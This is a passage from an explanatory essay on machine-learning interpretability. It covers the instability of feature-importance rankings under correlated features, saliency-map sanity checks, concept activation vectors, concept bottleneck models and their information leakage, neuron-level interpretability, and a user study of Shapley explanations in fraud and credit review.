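| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

For trees with one split, a corrected formula of 1 / (1 − 0.6r²) fits better. It gives 1.6 at r = 0.8 and never exceeds 2.5, whereas the original ratio grows without limit. The favored feature still gets extra credit, but at high correlations it gets far less than the original formula predicts.

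The comparison between types of model is probably more useful than the exact ratio. For a lasso, which keeps only one feature from a correlated group, the ratio is infinite. A random forest trains its trees independently, so one feature's early advantage doesn't carry over to later trees, and the ratio approaches 1 as trees are added. Two equally useful features can still swap ranks when the bank retrains a forest, but a reader who also sees the scores would notice that they are almost equal.

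### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how common the problem is. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each with different random seeds, ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, and examined every pair with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if the less common order of any such pair appeared in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

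The survey classed 68% of the datasets as unstable, counting a dataset even if the only features that changed places were near the bottom of the ranking. It did not measure how often the most important feature changes, although the paper summarizes the result that way. The definition also makes instability more likely in datasets with more features, because they have more pairs of features that can change places. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

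Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative estimate, since 20 models will often miss a pair that is just over the threshold. But a stable pair can also cross it by chance. They calculate that a pair whose less common order has a true frequency of 5% will appear unstable 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 50 such pairs and they varied independently, at least one would almost certainly cross the threshold. The survey shows that datasets with many features commonly have some unstable pair, but it doesn't measure how often the instability would change a conclusion.

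The instability also requires some source of variation. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, XGBoost produced the same ranking with every seed. A bank that keeps one model will get the same ranking each time it repeats the same exact calculation. The ranking may change when the bank retrains the model on new data or an auditor builds a comparable model.

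### Shuffling a feature and tracing its curve

SHAP is only one way to rank features. Another is the shuffling score mentioned earlier, called permutation importance, which Breiman proposed for random forests:

importance of feature j = average error after shuffling j − average error before

For the three models of late payments, the analyst can calculate this exactly. With squared error, shuffling a standardized feature with weight β raises the average error by 2β². The table compares this with shuffling both copies together and with removing one copy and retraining the model:

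| Model | Shuffle x₁ | Shuffle x₂ | Shuffle both together | Remove either one and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x₁ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2·x₂ | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Shuffling the two copies of the late-payments feature separately gives conflicting scores across the models, because each score correctly describes its own model and the models use the copies differently. Retraining without one copy gives that copy a score of zero, whichever copy is removed, because the other can replace it. Only shuffling both copies together shows that late payments matter in all three models.

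Like marginal Shapley values, shuffling also has the weakness of creating cases that could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model has to extrapolate, or predict for inputs unlike any in its training data.

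Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Linear regression recovered the correct order. In random forests and neural networks, the two correlated features ranked above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. A simpler simulation showed why. Its outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. No training case combined a high x₁ with a low x₂, so each tree based its predictions for that combination on cases that were high on both features or low on both. Shuffling x₂ to measure its importance moved cases into this empty region and changed their predictions, which made x₂ look important. The score accurately measured how the forest treated the altered cases, but it was a poor guide to how the forest used x₂ for real ones.

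Analysts can avoid most of this extrapolation by drawing each feature's new values only from those that are plausible given the other features. But this lowers the scores of correlated features. In a linear model whose two features have a correlation of 0.9, it cuts each score to 19% of its value under ordinary shuffling, because the other feature already determines most of the variation. Hooker and Mentch prefer such methods, or retraining without the feature, to ordinary shuffling. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) treats underestimating an important feature as just as serious a fault as extrapolation.

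Ordinary and conditional scores differ even in a linear model that extrapolates correctly, so a gap between them does not prove that the ordinary score is inflated. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether shuffling has forced a model to extrapolate. In its simulations, the test flagged correlated features but not independent ones.

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with a feature's value, instead of giving the feature a single score. To find the height of the curve at a debt ratio of 0.10, the bank sets every applicant's ratio to 0.10, leaves the other features alone, and averages the predictions. It repeats this for other ratios and joins the points. Like shuffling, this can create impossible applicants, such as people with large debts, low pay and a ratio of 0.10.

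The bank could instead average the predictions for only the real applicants whose debt ratio is close to 0.10. This avoids extrapolation but mixes the effects of different features. Suppose applicants whose debt ratio is 0.10 higher earn $5,000 less on average and have the same number of late payments. In the bank's original formula, the higher ratio adds 0.40 to the log-odds and the lower income adds another 0.10. The curve would therefore rise by 0.50, although the debt ratio accounts for only 0.40.

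*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) introduced accumulated local effects to avoid both problems. The bank sorts applicants into narrow bands by debt ratio, such as 0.40 to 0.45. For each applicant, it runs the model with the ratio set to each end of the band and the other features unchanged, then records the difference in output. It averages the differences within each band and adds up the averages from the lowest band to the highest to form a curve. Finally, it shifts the curve so that its average over all applicants is zero. Each altered applicant stays close to a real one, and taking differences removes the effect of income. In this example, the curve rises by the correct 0.40 for each increase of 0.10 in the ratio.

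Zhu and Apley turn such local effects into importance scores by adding up each feature's small effects along many paths through the data and measuring how much the resulting curves vary. In their tests, the rankings agreed closely with those from SHAP and permutation importance when the model extrapolated well, and were more reliable when it did not. A feature that the model does not use gets a score of zero. But the method scores one model at a time, so equally good models can still rank the features differently. For example, x₁ and x₂ get scores of 4 and 0 for the model 2·x₁, 0 and 4 for 2·x₂, and 1 and 1 for x₁ + x₂.

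### The Bank of England staff experiment

Cickovic and Serafino, of the Bank of England, published a larger test in June 2026 in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank's staff blog. They generated artificial datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in some datasets and correlated in others, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The outcome was always a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

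The researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, compared the top ten with the true order, and repeated the experiment 500 times. With independent features, agreement was close to perfect. With correlated features, the median rank correlation was mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, and some individual runs had a negative correlation. In many runs, one of the three truly most important features was missing from the top ten.

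Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods become unreliable under realistic conditions and can hide what drives a model's behavior. But they took the true order of the features from the weights they used to generate the data, and they did not compare the explanations with what each fitted model had learned. A low score could therefore mean that the explanation was wrong about the model, that the model had learned something different from the true formula, or that the method measures something other than the size of a weight.

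The linear regression can help separate these possibilities. Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, permutation importance depends only on a feature's estimated weight and its spread, whatever the correlations. The partial dependence plot is a straight line whose slope is the estimated weight. Extrapolation doesn't distort either method, because the model uses the same linear formula everywhere. The estimated weights should also be accurate with 50,000 rows. If the noise and the features each have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in a weight is only about 0.014, even when the other features explain 90% of that feature's variance. Poor agreement for the regression would therefore suggest much larger noise, true weights that are very close together, or features with different spreads, which both methods take into account but a ranking by weight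 ignores.

For the other three models, the errors probably come from both the fitted model and the method. Permutation importance would correctly rank features with equal spread if it were applied to the true formula. A random forest only approximates that formula, and it does so worst in regions without data, where shuffling puts the test points. The forest may also have divided its splits among correlated features in proportions that differ from the true weights. An accurate description of the forest would then count as an error in this experiment. Zhu and Apley argue that when a model is poor, misleading importance scores are the model's fault, because a method can only interpret the model it is given.

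The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had also compared each explanation of the linear regression with that regression's own weights, and applied each method directly to the true formula. It is strong evidence against using such rankings to find out what causes an outcome, even when the correlations are modest, but weaker evidence that the rankings misrepresent how a bank's model reached its decisions.

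### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to remove duplicates before training. If two credit bureaus always report the same number, the bank loses nothing by dropping one. Features that only partly overlap are harder to handle, because each may hold information the other lacks, and removing either one changes the predictions. The choice of which to keep can also mislead readers. In a simulation in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026), feature 600 helped generate the outcome, but feature 599 took its place in the good sparse models. Those models may predict just as well, but a reader would conclude that the wrong feature matters. The bank also has to remove features one at a time. Both late-payment records score zero in the retraining column of the table, so deleting every feature that scores zero would lose the information entirely.

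Another option is a score designed for correlated features. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose ExCIR, which needs only the existing inputs and predictions. For each case, the software multiplies the feature's distance from its typical value by the prediction's distance from its own typical value. The product pᵢ is positive if both are high or both are low. The score is

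½ × (1 + Σpᵢ / Σ|pᵢ|)

which is 1 if the feature and the prediction always move together, 0 if they always move in opposite directions, and ½ if the two tendencies cancel out.

This calculation never creates an impossible applicant, and it ranks the duplicates consistently. Because 2·x₁, 2·x₂ and x₁ + x₂ make the same predictions, x₁ and x₂ both score 1 under all three models. But x₂ gets the highest possible score even when the model ignores it, so the method is not faithful, and an auditor could not use it to check whether a model takes age as an input. The scores are also easy to misread, because a feature that lowers the predicted risk, such as income, scores below ½ and would rank beneath an irrelevant one.

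A follow-up by the same group has a more basic problem. Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, define the score as

n[(x̄ − m)² + (ȳ − m)²] / [Σ(xᵢ − m)² + Σ(yᵢ − m)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the feature and the prediction, and m is the midpoint between them. This formula uses only the average and spread of each quantity. An analyst could shuffle the feature's values among all the applicants, which would destroy any relationship with the prediction, and the score would stay the same. It therefore cannot measure how a feature and a prediction vary together, which is its stated purpose.

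Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping related features and explaining each group as a unit. This works well for the duplicates, since shuffling both records together gives 8 for every model. For the refused loan applicant, the bank could report that income (+0.24) and the debt ratio (+0.60) together contributed +0.84. Another good model might split the contribution differently between the two features and still give a similar total.

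The applicant would no longer see how much each feature contributed to the total, which matters to someone deciding whether to dispute an income figure or a debt. A group total can also hide large effects that cancel out. In the earlier model that subtracted transfers from deposits to estimate pay, an applicant with average pay and high transfers would get a group total of zero, although the model relied heavily on both features.

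Someone also has to choose the groups. Income may be correlated with the debt ratio, and the debt ratio with card use, while income and card use are only weakly correlated. A rule based on a correlation threshold could put all three in one group or leave one out. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* tested this choice on FogNet, a neural network that predicts coastal fog from gridded weather data. The explanations were highly sensitive to how the researchers grouped the grid cells, and relying on one grouping was misleading. The researchers recommend comparing several groupings, since each tests the model in a different way. This is reasonable advice for a developer, but a loan applicant would have little use for several explanations of the same decision.

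Caraker and colleagues instead keep the features separate and average over models. Their method, DASH, trains at least 25 models with different random seeds and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values. To decide whether two features are tied, the analyst calculates the difference between their scores in each model and then

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

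where M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, the features count as tied. The method gives up a complete ranking in exchange for a stable one. A tie means only that the models did not provide enough evidence to separate the features, so a test with five models will report ties that a larger one might resolve.

Caraker and colleagues state that averaging 25 models reduces the rate of changed orders to below 1%, but some of their results are higher. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models lowered the rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. For the two measurements of cell size in the breast cancer data, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so there was apparently no second average to compare with the first. Their formula gives about 120 models for this pair. The number needed grows with (σ/Δ)², where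 Δ is the average difference in importance and σ is how much that difference varies between models, so a difference half as large requires four times as many models.

The bigger problem is that an average over 25 models does not describe the one that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the researchers consulted. Averaging gives each applicant a single result, but the bank's model may have relied mostly on salary while the average ranks bonus first or shows a tie. A lender that must give reasons for a refusal needs to explain the model it used. The average is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which features are generally informative, or to an auditor who needs to know whether a ranking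 would stay the same after retraining.

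## Pixels, words and learned concepts as units of explanation

Grouping works for income and the debt ratio because an applicant knows what both terms mean. A photograph has no such features. If software reported that the pixel in row 112, column 87 had added 0.003 to the predicted chance of skin cancer, a doctor couldn't judge whether that made sense. The pixel's brightness means nothing without its neighbors, and if the camera moved slightly, the same position would show something else. Translating inputs back into familiar terms helps with tables but not with pixels, because "brightness" is already a familiar term.

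People describe pictures with concepts such as "striped" or "curly", but a network computes with pixel values and internal numbers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tried to bridge this gap in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The usual explanation is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colors each pixel by its attribution and leaves viewers to work out what the colored regions have in common.

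### Two reasons for the same heatmap

Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate the chance that a mole is a melanoma. Both start at 10%. Model A adds 70 percentage points if the mole has several colors, and model B adds 70 if its border is irregular. One patient's mole has both properties. To make a heatmap, an analyst divides a photograph of the mole into nine squares, one of which contains the whole mole, and covers each square in turn with an image of plain skin.

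| Change to the photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Cover any square without the mole | 80% | 80% |
| Cover the mole | 10% | 10% |
| Make the mole a single color | 10% | 80% |
| Smooth the mole's border | 80% | 10% |

The heatmap uses only the first three rows, so it is identical for both models, with the mole bright and everything else dark. The last two rows show that the models use different features, but the analyst has to think of color and border before running those tests. Smaller squares might distinguish these two models, since a border lies at the edge of a mole, but they could not distinguish a model that uses the color of an area from one that uses the texture of the same area.

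A heatmap can show that a model relies on the wrong part of a picture, such as a ruler beside a mole, but if the model relies on the right part, the heatmap cannot show whether it uses the right property of that part.

### Words and retrieved passages

Text has a similar problem, because a word's effect depends on its sentence. Language models also split text into tokens, many of which are fragments of words with no meaning of their own. Suppose the bank's model reads an applicant's letter that says "I have never missed a payment" and predicts a 10% risk of default. The predicted risk is 40% without "never", 20% without "missed", and 20% without both words. The Shapley values are −15 percentage points for "never" and +5 for "missed". An applicant who saw these numbers could reasonably complain that the bank had counted "missed" as a fault. If the analyst treats "never missed" as a single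 feature, its value is −10 points, which makes sense to a reader. Deleting words also leaves broken sentences, which are as unrealistic as impossible applicants.

Whole passages are a more natural unit for systems in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. The analyst deletes one passage at a time and records how far the probability of the original answer falls. A reader can open and check a passage, but not a fragment of a word. If two passages state the same rule, the analyst has to delete both to see its effect, as with the two identical credit records. Even then, the fall in probability doesn't show which sentence mattered or whether the model interpreted it correctly.

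### Patches and class activation maps

The first fixes for images also used units larger than pixels. LIME scores patches of similar pixels, often called superpixels. Class activation maps use units from inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs a stack of small grids, each recording where a certain pattern occurs in the picture. GradCAM, a popular version, explains the score for "zebra" by using gradients to measure how much each grid affects that score. It then weights the grids by their effect, adds them up and stretches the result over the picture. The map is blurry but usually covers a recognizable part of the picture.

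Both repairs make a heatmap easier to look at. They still report only locations, so the two melanoma models would remain indistinguishable.

### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

An edge detector can outline the animal in a photograph without using a model, so a heatmap that does the same may look convincing without reflecting what a network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network could only guess on new pictures, so its heatmaps should have looked different from those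 of one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomized many layers, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which preserves the picture's structure.

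These tests have become routine. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports heatmaps that pass the random-weights test and a harder one, in which researchers delete the highlighted pixels from the training pictures and check that a new network trained on the edited pictures does much worse. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the random-weights test on a newer kind of network. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents passing the tests as only a necessary condition. For example, a method could pass them on both melanoma models and still not reveal that the two models have different reasons for their decisions.

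Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that, like heatmaps, several newer techniques can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, including some techniques that look for concepts inside networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

Kim and colleagues tested whether people can read heatmaps correctly. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, then removed the captions to find out whether a network relied on the picture or the words. Fifty online workers then judged this from heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They identified the more important source 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The caption and the object were in different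 places, so the task depended on location, which heatmaps should be best at showing.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues proposed asking instead how much a concept matters to a network. The analyst defines the concept with examples, in the following steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations, which are the numbers that one chosen layer outputs for each picture.
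3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones by their activations.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped side. This is the concept activation vector, v.

The network's sensitivity to stripes for a given picture is then

S = ∇h · v

where h is the score for "zebra" and ∇h is its gradient with respect to the layer's activations. Suppose the layer has only two numbers, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −0.5). Then S = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so a small step of 0.1 toward "striped" raises the zebra score by about 0.08. The final score, called TCAV, is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If this is true of 90 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9.

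Any two sets of pictures produce a direction, even if the "concept" is a random collection. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed a misleading result in which dots seemed to matter for zebras.

In two widely used networks, the method confirmed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also showed that "female" mattered for aprons, although nobody had trained the networks to recognize gender. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, a sign of moderate disease had a high score for the mild grade, which may explain why the model often graded mild cases as moderate. In the experiment with captions, TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on. But Kim and colleagues did not ask people to interpret those scores,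 so the experiment does not show that people would have understood them better than heatmaps.

Another limit is that the score counts only the sign of S, so a concept that raises the model's zebra score by a trivial amount for every zebra image still gets 1.0. Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair have overlapping directions, which brings back the problem of correlated features. The analyst's examples also determine what the concept means. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes, the closest matches were pinstripes, so the "CEO" direction may largely represent suits. Finally, analysts can test only the concepts they think of.

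### Concept bottleneck models

A concept activation vector describes a network that already exists. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead built networks that must base their predictions on named concepts. The first part, g, estimates the concepts from the picture, x, and the second part, f, uses only those estimates to make the prediction, so the output is f(g(x)). This is the readable model from earlier, with learned concepts in place of table columns.

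In one of their two tests, the network graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use. A simplified version with two concepts might calculate

severity = 0.2 + 0.7 × joint narrowing + 0.6 × bone spurs

Suppose the network estimates 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs, which gives a severity of 2.1. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the x-ray image. She changes the bone spur value to 0, and the severity falls to 0.9. A heatmap could have shown her that the network relied on that spot, but it would have given her no way to correct the mistake about the spur.

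The correction changes only the model's estimate of a concept, so the concept need not cause the disease. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting the estimate of swelling can improve the prediction even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

The bottleneck models lost little or no accuracy in these tests. On x-rays, the best ones had an average error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing color, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%. Koh and colleagues also found that correcting some of the concepts raised accuracy well above that of the ordinary network, but they simulated the corrections, and a real radiologist will sometimes be wrong. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) reports that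 a good choice of which concepts to correct can cut errors more than tenfold compared with the earlier procedure, for the same number of corrections.

The bird labels are also questionable because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. A crow was labeled as having "black wings" even if the photograph hid its wings. A network could recognize the species first and then output its usual attributes, in which case the concepts would explain very little about the network's decision.

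### Information that leaks past the named concepts

A bottleneck explains a prediction only if each concept carries the information its name suggests. Suppose a network outputs 0.91 for "black wings" when it sees a crow and 0.94 when it sees a raven. Both values mean yes, but the second part of the network can learn to use the difference between them to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning the network's estimate of a concept carries more information about the outcome than the true concept does. In another form, information passes between concepts.

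Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make predictions worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a model that classifies people as male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". A reader would see that "young" contributed to the prediction, but not that the team name did.

Several recent papers have tried to measure the problem. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) describes a test that gives each training picture the concept labels of another picture and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the picture, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information elsewhere. LF-CBM, an earlier method that gets its concepts from a language model, leaked strongly in this test and a second one. The paper's own method showed no sign of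 leakage, though others have had little time to check that.

A low leakage score does not show that a model's concepts explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found average leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.108 for the highest-scoring design and 0.002 for the lowest. The last scored low because it predicts the outcome from the picture and bypasses its concepts, so they cannot explain the prediction. A better test is to change the concepts and see whether the decision changes accordingly. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) did this with both correct and deliberately wrong values, reasoning that a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to either.

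*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that some designs deliberately let information bypass the concepts, and that preventing this leakage can greatly reduce accuracy. If ten named concepts do not contain everything needed for a diagnosis, a model restricted to them has to do worse than one that sees the whole x-ray. Leakage may therefore partly explain why the early tests found only small losses in accuracy.

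### Letting the network supply the concepts

Experts may not know which concepts a task requires, and language models sometimes propose useless ones. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that language models suggested concepts such as "warm to the touch" for pictures of skin lesions. The researchers instead extract concepts from an ordinary trained network. MIT News reported the work in March 2026 in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*.

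The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. It minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in the list)

where a is the original set of activations, â is the version reconstructed from the list, and λ is the price of using more of the list. Ideally, each number then corresponds to one recognizable pattern. GPT-4.1 looks at pictures that activate a number strongly and pictures that do not, and proposes a name. It next marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 pictures. A bottleneck layer learns to recognize the concepts from these labels, and a linear model uses them to make the prediction. Naming and labeling cost about 16 cents per concept.

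De Santis and colleagues compared methods at a setting where, on average, five concepts account for 95% of the contributions to a class's score. (MIT News describes this as a limit of five concepts per prediction, which is stricter than the paper's definition.)

| Task | Original network | New method | Best rival tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
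| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new method clearly improves on competing methods, but it still scores 3 to 7 points lower than the original network. A hospital would have to decide whether the explanations are worth about seven more errors in every hundred skin lesions. The explanations can be useful. In one case, the model wrongly predicted a basal cell carcinoma because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that were not there. Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

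De Santis and colleagues also replaced the concept names with random words and repeated the labeling and training. With an earlier method, which labels a concept only on pictures of the classes it supposedly belongs to, random words matched the original network's accuracy using one or two concepts per prediction. This is possible because a concept that is positive only for crows identifies crows whatever the concept is called. With the new method, real concepts did better than random words when three to five concepts explained each prediction, but the advantage disappeared at about ten. Keeping explanations short therefore limits leakage but does not eliminate it.

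### Features inside a network

Sparse autoencoders come from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field use "feature" to mean something inside the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines features as "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations". For example, an internal feature might become active whenever a text mentions a city, although no input to the model is labeled "city".

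The simplest candidates for units of explanation inside a network are neurons, its individual computing units. Many researchers gave up on them because in some cases the same neuron responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these concepts.

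Cammarata challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how strictly one defines a single job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the idea on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

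Research at Anthropic supports a similar conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it added "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

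Understanding single neurons does not yet provide a usable explanation of a decision. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of these neurons had a clear label, the list would be too long for anyone to read. Additive models with thousands of terms have the same problem on a smaller scale.

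### Who chooses and names the concepts

Concepts replace a meaningless input with a name that seems meaningful, but the name may be wrong. The bank can define a late payment in a sentence, and an applicant can recount the payments. No such definition exists for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". In practice, the phrase means whatever the first part of the network learned from GPT-4.1's labels, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that this part remains a black box. Some names in their own results are doubtful. For example, several concepts for ordinary moles refer to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting around the mole. Even a careful observer could misname the "John" neuron by looking only at what activates it.

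A named concept is still an improvement over a heatmap because people can test it. A dermatologist who sees that the nests are absent from the lesion can change the concept's value and see whether the diagnosis changes. The hospital can also measure how often the network detects the concept correctly in the hospital's own patients, and should do so before showing the name to anyone. If detection is unreliable, the concept's contribution to the prediction is as hard to interpret as a pixel's, but the familiar name makes the problem much harder for a doctor to notice.

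## Whether feature explanations improve professional decisions

Researchers have to measure the effects of an explanation separately, because one can improve while another gets worse. A misleading concept name, for example, can make a doctor feel well informed while the diagnosis gets worse. If the bank's loan officers see a list of attributions beside each predicted risk, they may make more correct decisions, work faster, feel more confident or find the screen clearer, but they may also feel surer of decisions that are wrong.

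The comparison group also matters, because predictions usually help people even without an explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people working alone with people assisted by AI reported positive results. An experiment that compares explained predictions with no AI at all will therefore tend to make explanations look useful even if they add nothing. A fair test gives everyone the prediction and only some people the explanation.

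### Fraud, credit and 3,735 case reviews

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked 37 people to review cases from five datasets, including loan applications, pregnancies and card payments from a real fraud-detection system. Participants saw the model's risk score and could look up the raw data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a chart of the four largest Shapley values, calculated in one of eight ways. They then judged whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

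Each participant reviewed many cases, so the 3,735 reviews are not independent, and one habitually confident participant could distort a simple average. The researchers therefore used mixed-effects models, which estimate the effect of an explanation while allowing for lasting differences between groups of reviews, such as those by the same person. The models also adjusted for case difficulty and the participant's experience.

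The results are odds ratios, the numbers by which an explanation multiplies the odds of each outcome, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. If a participant would feel strongly confident in 40% of cases without an explanation, the odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.58 raises those odds to 1.05, or a probability of 51%.

| How the method fills in absent features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
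|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57* |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49* | 1.17 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79* |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal (each feature drawn separately) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52* |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58* | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55* | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional (cases with similar model outputs) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68* |

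The first two columns of ratios compare each version with no explanation. The last column compares each version with the average rating of all the explanations, because the control condition had no explanation to rate. Asterisks mark the statistically significant effects that the researchers highlight. The 1.30 for filtered conditional values is borderline.

No version of the explanations had a significant effect on accuracy. The best estimate was an odds ratio of 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. For someone who is right 80% of the time without an explanation, that range corresponds to being right 77% to 87% of the time with one, so a modest improvement remains possible. Explanations did not save time either, with estimates for the median review ranging from no change to 16% longer.

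Three of the eight versions clearly raised participants' confidence. Conditional values raised it most, although they can give credit to a feature the model does not use, so confidence was a poor guide to whether an explanation was faithful. Confidence did not follow clarity either. Joint-marginal values were the only version that participants found significantly clearer than average, but these values had a small and uncertain effect on confidence.

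Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. The warning is reasonable, but their main results do not measure how often explanations led people to accept a wrong score, and people can also become more confident while overruling a model.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. On four of the five datasets, at least 86% of participants said they did not know the subject, although many knew machine learning and Shapley values well. The experiment also could not show whether analysts learn to use explanations over months of work. Five of the seven authors have ties to Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and probably supplied the private payment data. These ties are a reason for caution about their advice on which version to use, but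 the finding on accuracy would do little to help sell explanations.

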